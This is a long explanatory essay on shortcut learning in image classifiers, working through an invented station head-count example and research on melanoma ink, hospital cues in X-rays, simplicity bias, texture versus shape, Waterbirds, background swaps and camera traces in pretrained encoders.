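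This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but how well an ink mark predicts melanoma depends on the clinic's marking habits. Suppose one clinic marks 60 per cent of its melanomas and 10 per cent of its harmless moles, so that a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. At a second clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it, a mark gives no information about melanoma, but a network trained at the first clinic would still multiply the odds by six for every patient. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for a network unless its makers have taken specific measures against the effect.

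Whether surgical markings mislead a model can depend on the task as well as the clinic. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for distinguishing melanomas that have invaded deeper skin from those that have not. Its developers kept photographs with surgical markings. They thought the ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in their collection needed removal and none was benign. However, they recognised a risk that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker melanomas.

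If a doctor marks a suspicious lesion and the mark raises the network's melanoma score, the score also partly repeats a suspicion the doctor already had, though it looks like a second opinion. A melanoma that the doctor thinks harmless is likely to be unmarked, so its score would not be raised in this way, even though that patient most needs an independent opinion.

Chest drains are used to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues note that they often appear in the NIH X-rays labelled as showing the condition. A network could learn to recognise the drain and miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis would be useful. Doctors everywhere use drains for collapsed lungs, so testing at another hospital might not expose the shortcut.

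Patients in the Mount Sinai collection were more likely to have a pneumonia label, so the hospital is informative in a sense. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients there have pneumonia, so the relevant score for that doctor is 0.805 rather than 0.931.

It therefore makes sense to call a cue spurious only for a particular use. Ink may help a system sort referrals at a clinic where doctors use it consistently, but it is a liability in a system meant to check the doctor's judgement. Zech and colleagues suggest models that combine images with clinical data, which could make it clearer how much each contributes. A doctor's concern could be entered as part of the clinical data, which would preserve that information while keeping the ink and ruler out of the photograph.

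## Why training favours the easier cue

Training changes a network's weights in whatever way reduces the prediction error, so an insect classifier can learn to rely on bubbles as well as wings if both reduce the error, even though nobody intended it to use bubbles. How heavily a model relies on a cue depends partly on how accurately the cue predicts the label and partly on how easily the model can learn it. For a simple enough model, only accuracy matters, and the platform example shows its effect in a few lines of algebra.

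### Fitting the platform example

Suppose the true count y averages 20 people across the station's photographs, with a standard deviation of 10, and the engineers have two measurements of the count in each photograph. The people signal p comes from a poor head detector and equals the true count plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The poster signal q, which is the subtraction from 100, equals the true count plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, so it is off by a little over two people on average.

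The engineers combine the signals in a linear model:

prediction = a × p + b × q + c

They choose a, b and c to minimise the average squared error. At the best values, the leftover error has no correlation with either signal, because otherwise a small change to that signal's weight would reduce the error further. This condition gives two equations. The true count has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 100. The errors add their own variance, so p has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and q has 100 + 9 = 109. The two signals have only the true count in common, so their covariance with each other, and with the true count, is 100. The equations are therefore

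200a + 100b = 100

100a + 109b = 100

and the solution is a = 0.076 and b = 0.847, or about 0.08 on people and 0.85 on the poster. The constant is 20 × (1 − a − b), or about 1.5, which makes the average prediction come out at 20.

| Signals the model uses | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None (always answer 20) | 10.0 people |
| People only | 7.1 people |
| Poster only | 2.9 people |
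| Both | 2.8 people |

These are the best possible weights for counting people in front of this wall, and leaving out the poster would make the error two and a half times as large. The poster gets 11 times the weight of the people signal because its error has one-eleventh the variance. If the head detector made no errors, the same equations would give the people signal a weight of 1 and the poster a weight of 0. The linear model therefore relies on the poster only because its people signal is poor. But once the station changes the poster, the model still gives a weight of 0.85 to a signal that no longer indicates the size of the crowd.

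### Where a deep network differs

The linear model is given both signals, but a deep network has to learn its own from pixels, so the quality of its head detector depends on training. The network might be able to learn an excellent detector and still not do so.

In the platform example, adding the people signal without the poster would cut the average squared error from 100 to 50. Once the model uses the poster, the squared error is already down to 8.3, and adding the people signal only lowers it to 7.6. The gain from the same head detector is about 80 times smaller, and even a perfect detector could remove no more than the remaining 8.3. This suggests that a network that finds the poster early is under much less pressure to learn what a head looks like. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical account by Pezeshki and colleagues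 of a related effect in classifiers, where training captures only some of the predictive features.

The strength of a signal also matters for a deep network, though not for the linear model. If the engineers recorded p in tens of people instead of single people, least squares would multiply its weight by ten and every prediction would stay the same. But when a deep network is trained for a limited time, a faint signal and a strong one can carry identical information and still differ in how likely they are to become part of the learned rule.

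### Simplicity bias

To test the effect of simplicity, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue as simpler when a classifier needs fewer cuts to get the best possible accuracy from it. Suppose a cue is a single number. If all the positive values belong to one class and all the negative values to the other, one cut separates the classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts. The paper's everyday example is telling white swans from bears. Colour needs only about one cut and fails only on polar bears, while shape could separate the animals almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule.

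In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, each example consisted of 50 numbers: one simple, one-cut cue and 49 complex, five-band cues. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which cues a trained network relied on, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples, which destroyed its link with the class. They then scored how well the network ranked the examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple cue but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex cues at once. The result was the same with 249 complex cues and one simple cue.

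The networks could learn the complex cues. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy.

The image version of the experiment is closer to the poster example. Each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four used only the digit. Yet one of the four designs, when trained on the vehicles alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4 per cent of the time.

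Shah and colleagues found that networks may keep relying on a simple cue even when other cues are always right, whereas the linear platform model would have dropped the poster for a perfect head detector. They added noise to the simple cue, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent, and gave the networks several seven-band cues that were always right. Networks of six sizes, with training settings chosen by an extensive search, all relied on the noisy simple cue and got 94 to 95 per cent of examples right on an ordinary held-out test. Without that cue in the data, they got 100 per cent.

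The networks' accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. The simple cue can't account for that, so the networks had probably memorised many of the exceptions.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary photographs. The researchers built the cues themselves, and they only hypothesise that real spurious cues are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because a feature had no general, rigorous definition. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than a modern image model. The poster rule looks simple when measured by the number of cuts it needs, since the count falls in a straight line as more of the poster comes into view, but nobody has measured how many cuts are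 needed to recognise a commuter.

### Predictive cues and available cues

Hermann and colleagues varied two properties of a cue separately. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

The researchers generated each example from two hidden numbers, an intended cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a potential shortcut that was right no more often. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution, in some experiments by 64. The cues were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. The resulting bias is 0 when the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify, and its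 maximum is 1.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones when the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the intended cue. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step, which practically every modern network has, was enough to produce a bias towards the shortcut.

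Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically for very wide networks with two layers. In a linear network, the relative strength of the cues makes no difference to how much the model relies on each. In a network built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), the model relies more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the strength of the cue in the input, and μ is how far apart the cue sets the two classes, which is larger for more predictive cues. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, training favours the less accurate cue once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so the 1.24 threshold should not be expected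 in practice.

In pictures, a cue's strength can mean its size. The researchers drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours as the two cues. A ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the circle when it was larger. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied on it too heavily, even when it was the less predictive cue. A poster covers far more of the picture than any passenger's head does, and the hospital cue in the pneumonia study was also large.

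Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the label 99 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the background did. The more reliable they made the background, the worse a ResNet-18 did on images whose background suggested the wrong label. An ideal classifier would have changed far less. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. These edits weaken the background without making the bird more informative, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that availability matters in realistic pictures.

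A cue's accuracy and its availability may not be entirely independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from the model and finds that it is higher for shortcuts that correlate more strongly with the right label. If so, the poster's accuracy would favour it both directly and by making it more available. The paper also found a different kind of shortcut in Waterbirds, where land birds are more common. Its measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns after the others.

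### Which cues win when all are equally good

When every cue is equally predictive, accuracy cannot explain why a network favours one over another. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different designs (a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then measured how far each network's answers followed each cue.

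All three designs favoured the cues in much the same order. On computer-drawn shapes, the networks strongly favoured colour. On photographs of faces, no cue dominated to that extent, but the networks generally favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues connect the two results and conclude that the networks were relying on skin colour. A system meant to estimate age could therefore learn to detect ethnicity instead if the two coincided in its training images.

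None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on the face images where the cues agreed. The researchers suspect there was another cue they had not labelled. Any experiment of this kind has this problem, because researchers can only compare cues they have thought of.

### When the intended cue is always right

A classifier can keep relying on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, even in easy tasks where the intended cue is sufficient for every example. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) identify two causes of this in linear classifiers. First, handling most examples with the shortcut and the few exceptions separately may take smaller weights than handling every example with the intended cue. Second, training stops before the shortcut has faded.

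A simplified example illustrates the effect of training time. Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether the platform is busy (+1) or quiet (−1). The head cue h is always right, and the poster cue r is right in 90 per cent of photographs. The classifier computes a score, a × h + b × r, and labels the platform busy if the score is positive. Training adjusts a and b to minimise a standard penalty, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the correct answer. The penalty shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in right answers, but it never reaches zero.

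Both weights start at zero. The poster agrees with the answer in 90 per cent of photographs and disagrees in 10 per cent, so the first steps raise b at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the rate of a. The head cue could do the whole job alone, but the formula for the penalty doesn't take that into account. Later, the classifier is already confident about the photographs where the cues agree, and the conflicting ones start to hold b back. Once a is fairly large, the two effects balance when

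0.9 × e^(−(a + b)) = 0.1 × e^(−(a − b))

which gives b = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. After that b stays where it is. Only a continues to grow, and it grows so slowly that going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as it took to reach 5.

When a is 5, the classifier labels every training photograph correctly. But on a dim evening, the head cue might have only a fifth of its usual strength while the poster wrongly indicates a quiet platform. The score for a busy platform is then 5 × 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the classifier labels it quiet. This error occurs in a linear model with two equally strong cues, so it doesn't depend on simplicity or availability, though those would presumably make it worse.

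### Texture and shape

The best-known bias of image networks is towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people shown hundreds of these pictures identified them by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to classify them by texture, labelling the cat an elephant.

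Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already found something similar. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but the networks gave the same labels as before.

Networks may favour texture over shape because texture is more available, meaning easier to extract from the image. A network can recognise a patch of fur anywhere in the picture by itself, but it has to combine distant parts of the image to recognise an outline. Hermann and colleagues mention an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues that supports this. The images in that experiment had texture in the background as well as on the object, and the more the researchers faded the background texture, the more the networks classified by shape.

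Researchers now dispute whether networks depend on texture. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours, but the network might lose little accuracy without that cue. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppresses one kind of information at a time. It finds that networks for everyday photographs rely mainly on shape, medical ones emphasise colour, and those for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. If medical networks do rely on colour, purple ink on a mole could be especially misleading to them.

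Recent results with conflicting cues are also less lopsided. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent when only the object's outline was present. People scored 87 per cent for shape and 56 per cent for texture. The tests differed because people were told to name one or the other, but that can't explain the gap in shape recognition, since the networks' two figures combined are still lower than the human score for shape. These networks were weak at recognising shape more than they were overwhelmingly biased towards texture.

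The largest recent comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, also found that networks have trouble with overall shape. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to a news agency report, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some showed only a texture with no outline, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the detail but destroyed the overall shape.

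No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only cue. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on images together with text were closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

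This is good evidence that the difficulty with shape is widespread and not limited to the four networks from 2019. It doesn't settle the dispute about everyday photographs, where a network may have local pieces of outline to work with and images like a cat made of crosses are unusual. Neither the agency report nor Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) gives accuracy scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

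Researchers also disagree about the cause. In the position paper *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the preference for texture comes from the architecture of convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches, and that more data will not remove it. But at least one experiment suggests that training matters a good deal. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports on networks whose training imitated the development of human sight, tested on 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene were arranged to form a hidden shape. These networks named the scene in about 20 per cent of the pictures, compared with roughly 60 per cent for other models. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the shape in fewer than 9 per cent. Architecture may still limit how well a network can use shape, but a threefold difference in reliance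 on the scene is hard to explain if the training images don't matter.

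## Why tests miss the fault and a change of scene exposes it

The station's held-out test misses the poster shortcut because the engineers shuffle the photographs before setting 200 aside for testing. Anything common in the training photographs, including the poster, is therefore about as common in the test ones.

Some definitions of a spurious correlation would exclude the poster. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes one that covers only correlations found in "training but not in test data", and the poster's link with the head count holds in both.

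### What a test score averages over

Return to the simpler task of labelling the platform busy or quiet. In most photographs the poster points to the right label. These are aligned images. In a few conflicting images it points to the wrong label, for instance when a large crowd stands at one end, clear of the poster. The classifier's accuracy on any set of images is then

accuracy = (share of aligned images × accuracy on them) + (share of conflicting images × accuracy on those)

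Suppose the classifier is right on 98 per cent of aligned images and 40 per cent of conflicting ones. The table compares it with a second classifier that ignores the poster and is right on 94 per cent of both kinds.

| Share of aligned images | Classifier that relies on the poster | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 50% | 69% | 94% |
| 0% | 40% | 94% |

If 95 per cent of the station's photographs are aligned, a random held-out test would produce the results in the first row. Only about 10 of the 200 test photographs conflict, so six errors among them barely affect the score. The classifier with the shortcut even scores a point higher than the one without it, so engineers who keep the best-scoring model would keep that one. Testing on 20,000 photographs from the same camera would give the same 95 per cent more precisely.

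### When the poster comes down

To see the effect on a head count, take the linear model from the platform example, which put a weight of about 0.08 on people and 0.85 on the poster. Suppose the station removes the poster and leaves a bare wall. The model can't find the poster, so it treats it as fully hidden. The plain subtraction would give 100, but a learned signal may level off near the top of its training range. Few of the station's photographs show more than 50 people, so suppose this signal stops at 50. The people signal still works, and for simplicity it makes no error here. On an empty platform the model reports

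0.076 × 0 + 0.847 × 50 + 1.5 = 44 people

and with 40 people on the platform it reports

0.076 × 40 + 0.847 × 50 + 1.5 = 47 people

Forty passengers have raised the model's count by three. Over the station's usual mix of crowds, its typical error is now about 27 people, compared with 2.8 when the poster was up. Always answering 20 would be more accurate, with a typical error of 10.

Yet the output looks plausible. Both counts fall within the 0 to 80 that staff are used to, and the number still rises a little when people arrive. It is even correct when about 47 people are on the platform, so someone who checks it only at peak rush hour might find nothing wrong. If the signal had reached 100, the model would have reported 86 people on an empty platform, and somebody would probably have questioned that.

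The error appears all at once because the model depends mainly on a single object, the poster, which workers can remove in an afternoon. If the poster instead faded so that the model lost sight of another 1 per cent of it each month, the count would rise by about 0.85 people a month. Staff could spot that trend by occasionally recounting a few photographs, and engineers could correct for it by retraining the model on recent ones. When workers remove the poster, a test the day before gives no warning, and every stored photograph is then out of date. Errors from a sudden change are easier to trace, but only if somebody is still counting by hand.

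Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled images, some of them using the model's own confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between the label and some other attribute. The failure disappeared when the researchers looked at one category at a time, which removes that correlation. These methods would therefore be a poor way to detect this fault.

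### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, to measure how far a model's accuracy on some kinds of image can fall below its average. Hermann and colleagues later used the same set. In the training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds were on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds were on land. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

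The researchers also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Few of the men in the collection are blond, so gender is a cue for hair colour even though the researchers pasted nothing together. The table gives results for ordinary training, with and without two common restraints that stop a network from fitting its training images perfectly.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
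|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

The Waterbirds averages follow the accuracy formula, with four groups instead of two. The test set had equal numbers of each bird on land and water, so that the rare groups were large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training images, so the average of 97.3 per cent is roughly what the model would have scored on a random held-out test. If the worst group is also the smallest, as seems likely, getting 40 per cent of it wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

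Checking the training images group by group would not have helped either, because the fully trained network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, presumably by memorising the exceptions. On CelebA, the penalty raised average accuracy by a point but lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points, so an engineer choosing by the average would have picked the network that did worse on its weakest group.

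These figures are seven years old, but ordinary training can still give a similar result. Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3 per cent on Waterbirds before any repair. However, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three pretrained models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation" in Waterbirds. The researchers mention this only to explain why they dropped a measurement, and they give no reason for the result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model would score 60 per cent.

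### Swapped backgrounds

The 95 per cent link between object and background in Waterbirds is artificial and may be stronger than most. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) instead tested networks trained on ordinary photographs. They took images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images.

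In one version of the test, the new background came from an image of the same class, so a dog might move from one garden to another. In a second version, the background came from a random class. Cutting and pasting leaves the same rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network depends on the right kind of background.

A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 96.3 per cent on the original test images, 89.9 per cent with a background from the same class and 75.6 per cent with one from a random class. The gap between the last two scores was 14.3 points, and it ranged from about 13 to 22 points across the networks trained on the nine classes. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps, of 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the larger number of images or the finer classes explained the difference, and found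 no evidence for either.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of objects, they found at least one background that led a network to answer with the background's class. This figure is a worst case from a search through many backgrounds, not a typical failure rate. The most misleading insect background fooled the network on about half of the non-insect objects, and most backgrounds fooled it much less often.

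A more recent experiment measures the effect in finer steps. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from ImageNet photographs and used software to fill the holes, leaving 1,137 empty scenes. They then pasted in other objects, from close relatives of the original to objects with no obvious connection to it. They measured relatedness by comparing the weights that each of ten trained classifiers uses to recognise each class.

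Accuracy fell steadily as the object and the scene became less related, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. This happened in all 35 models, including CLIP, and the trend remained when the researchers accounted for the size and position of the pasted object. When given the empty scenes, six representative models named the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes. So models still use the background, which still carries a lot of information about the object.

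The steady decline in accuracy depends partly on how relatedness is measured. The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured it with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or with a text model. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. Moving an object to an unfamiliar scene lowers accuracy on average, but not in every case.

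### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the platform example, relying on the poster gives a better fit than relying on the people signal. Sometimes two rules fit equally well, as with the two networks near the start that both had L = 4, one by finding passengers and the other by reading the poster. A held-out test can't separate them, and the engineers may get one or the other by luck.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They changed only the seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score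 on the ordinary test was only weakly related to its rank on the pixelated images.

The researchers found something similar in a system for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. They compared ten copies that differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training images than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggests that the small sample doesn't explain the extra variation. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable on all four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

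Pixelation lowered the ImageNet networks' scores by about 56 points on average, while the choice of seed made a difference of only a few points either way. Pixelation is not a spurious cue, so this experiment does not show that some copies had learned a shortcut and others had not. Still, engineers who retrain a network and get the same test score can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one on a new camera.

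### How often models fail completely

None of the networks tested on swapped backgrounds failed as badly as the platform counter. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that complete failure is uncommon. Gwern's main reason is that people routinely use image networks in settings unlike their training images and find that they work. If biased data often made systems useless, critics should be able to cite many failed projects instead of repeating the tank story. Large collections also come from many photographers, places and cameras, so few simple shortcuts work across hundreds of classes. Gwern adds that the problem tends to be self-limiting, because each mistake in use can become a training example for the next version.

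Gwern cites Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as evidence. They trained a car classifier, of a type older than today's deep networks, on each of six image collections and tested every classifier on all six. The ImageNet classifier scored 57 on its own collection and 36 on another, PASCAL. Gwern treats these figures as accuracy and points out that no classifier scored near zero on any collection, so they must have learned something general about cars.

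The scores are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them. There were 50 images with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5. The classifier trained on Caltech-101, which contains neatly centred objects, scored 96.9 on that collection. On SUN09, which contains whole scenes, it scored 7.5, close to the score of a random ranking. SUN09 is difficult, but a classifier trained on it scored 28.2 there.

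However, the fall from 57 to 36 could be entirely due to PASCAL's images being harder, rather than to a shortcut. A classifier trained on PASCAL itself scored only 35.2 on PASCAL, slightly less than the one trained on ImageNet. The average over all the pairings is better evidence, because each collection counts equally as the familiar one and the unfamiliar one. For cars, the average score was 53.4 when classifiers were tested on the collection they were trained on, and 27.5 when they were tested on the others.

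Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to identify which of 12 collections an image came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guessing, so the collections evidently have recognisable styles, much as the hospitals' X-rays did. Torralba and Efros list several possible causes, including the kinds of scene that collectors choose, the angles that photographers prefer and the choice of images without the object. If a car detector is trained with only a narrow range of images without cars, it may not need to learn what distinguishes a car from a van, and a test from the same collection will not expose that gap.

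Later work found that the gap persisted with better methods and larger collections. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) repeated the comparison for cars and cows using features from a neural network, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar collections remained large. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) used modern collections, most of them much larger and gathered from the web. On each collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. This error comes from a general training exercise without labels, so it cannot be converted into a number of wrong answers.

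The other evidence for Gwern's side comes from rebuilt tests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models changed little. The best models on the old tests were still the best on the new ones, and they generally lost less accuracy.

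Gwern counts these losses as small, but Recht and colleagues equate the loss on ImageNet with about five years of progress. They attribute it to slightly harder images in the new tests, since keeping only the easiest ones brought the ImageNet scores back almost exactly to their original level. Either way, the result has little bearing on shortcuts, because the new ImageNet pictures came from the same photo-sharing website and a similar period, so most of the old cues were probably still there. The station would be running a similar test if it tried its counter on another 200 photographs from the same platform, with the poster still on the wall.

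Mistakes get corrected only if somebody finds out the right answer. At the station, nobody counts heads once the model is running, so a wrong count never becomes a labelled example. A hospital may eventually learn the right diagnosis, but often long after the model has given its answer. The lack of well-known disasters is also weak evidence that the problem is minor, because a model can do badly on a small group for years while its average accuracy barely changes, and a company that does notice has little incentive to publish what it found.

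There is no good figure for how often vision models in ordinary use rely on spurious features. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) mentions in passing that such reliance is "quite common" in machine-learning benchmarks. But researchers build some benchmarks, including Waterbirds, to provoke it, so its frequency there is weak evidence of its frequency in ordinary use. Estimating that rate would require testing a broad sample of working systems, each after a change of scene.

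Gwern is probably right that few models trained on large, varied collections fail completely. But partial losses of accuracy are common in the experiments, and a model that loses 10 points on average can be wrong on nearly every image in some group. Complete failure is most likely for a model trained on a narrow collection, such as photographs from a single camera, so the tank story's critics have less reason for confidence in those cases.

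## Whether large pretrained vision models still do this

The poster is in all the station's photographs, but it would be in almost none of the billions of images on the web. Gwern's argument that few simple shortcuts work across a large, varied collection should therefore apply most strongly to very large models. Some results fit this. Three pretrained models did not seem to learn the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, and in the *iScience* comparison, networks trained on images together with text were closer to people overall.

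But variety in the training images weakens a cue only if the cue varies independently of the answer. Umbrellas go with rain nearly everywhere, so more photographs would reinforce the link. Engineers also often adapt a pretrained model to their own task using a small set of images, and the model can learn a local cue like the poster at that stage.

### Traces of the camera

Most large vision models contain an encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content should get similar lists, so other programs can label or search images by comparing the lists. Engineers often leave a pretrained encoder unchanged, so every system they build on it inherits its quirks.

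A photograph carries faint marks of its origin that people rarely notice. The lens and sensor affect the pixels, and JPEG compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, leaves small distortions that depend on the settings. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders preserve these marks. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, some from images alone (such as DINOv2), and some from images with captions (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP).

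The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict an image's JPEG settings from the encoder's output. Guessing among the six settings would be right 17 per cent of the time. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time on ImageNet pictures.

The camera itself is harder to identify. Owners of different cameras may photograph different things, so the researchers covered the central 95 per cent of each image and used different photographers for training and testing. The classifier still named the camera's maker correctly more than 20 per cent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent with some. Random guessing among the nine makers would be right 11 per cent of the time.

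The researchers also tested whether these traces affect object recognition, since a trace can be readable without doing so. They labelled each test image by looking up the most similar training images. Giving all the training images a different compression setting from the test image made little difference. For some encoders, accuracy changed much more when the compression setting depended on the label. It rose when only training images of the right class shared the test image's setting, and fell when only images of the wrong classes did. These cases correspond to the aligned and conflicting images described earlier, and a robustness test that degrades every image in the same way would miss the problem. However, the setup is extreme because it needs a specially prepared training set for each test image.

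For another test, the researchers took 730 pairs of ordinary photographs, each pair showing the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each of the 47 encoders had to find a photograph's partner among other pictures. All of them did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched. An encoder with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85 per cent, though most searches still succeeded. Only the camera type had changed, so it must have caused the extra failures.

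In August 2026, the same group argued in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that encoders retain these traces because the traces help predict labels and captions. For instance, web photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

To test this, they recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 different settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting, gave the rest random ones, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the link between class and setting became stronger, the networks became more sensitive to compression, and with strong links they were less accurate on the original test images. But when the researchers compressed the test images the same way as the training images, accuracy went up. A held-out test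 set compressed this way would therefore have given higher scores to the networks with the strongest shortcut. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's maker, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

The explanation seems to hold for captions as well. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million web images, with weak, natural and strong links between camera settings and the topic of the caption, and trained a CLIP-type model on each. Camera settings interfered most with the model trained on strong links, which was also the worst at recognition, while the model trained on weak links was the best.

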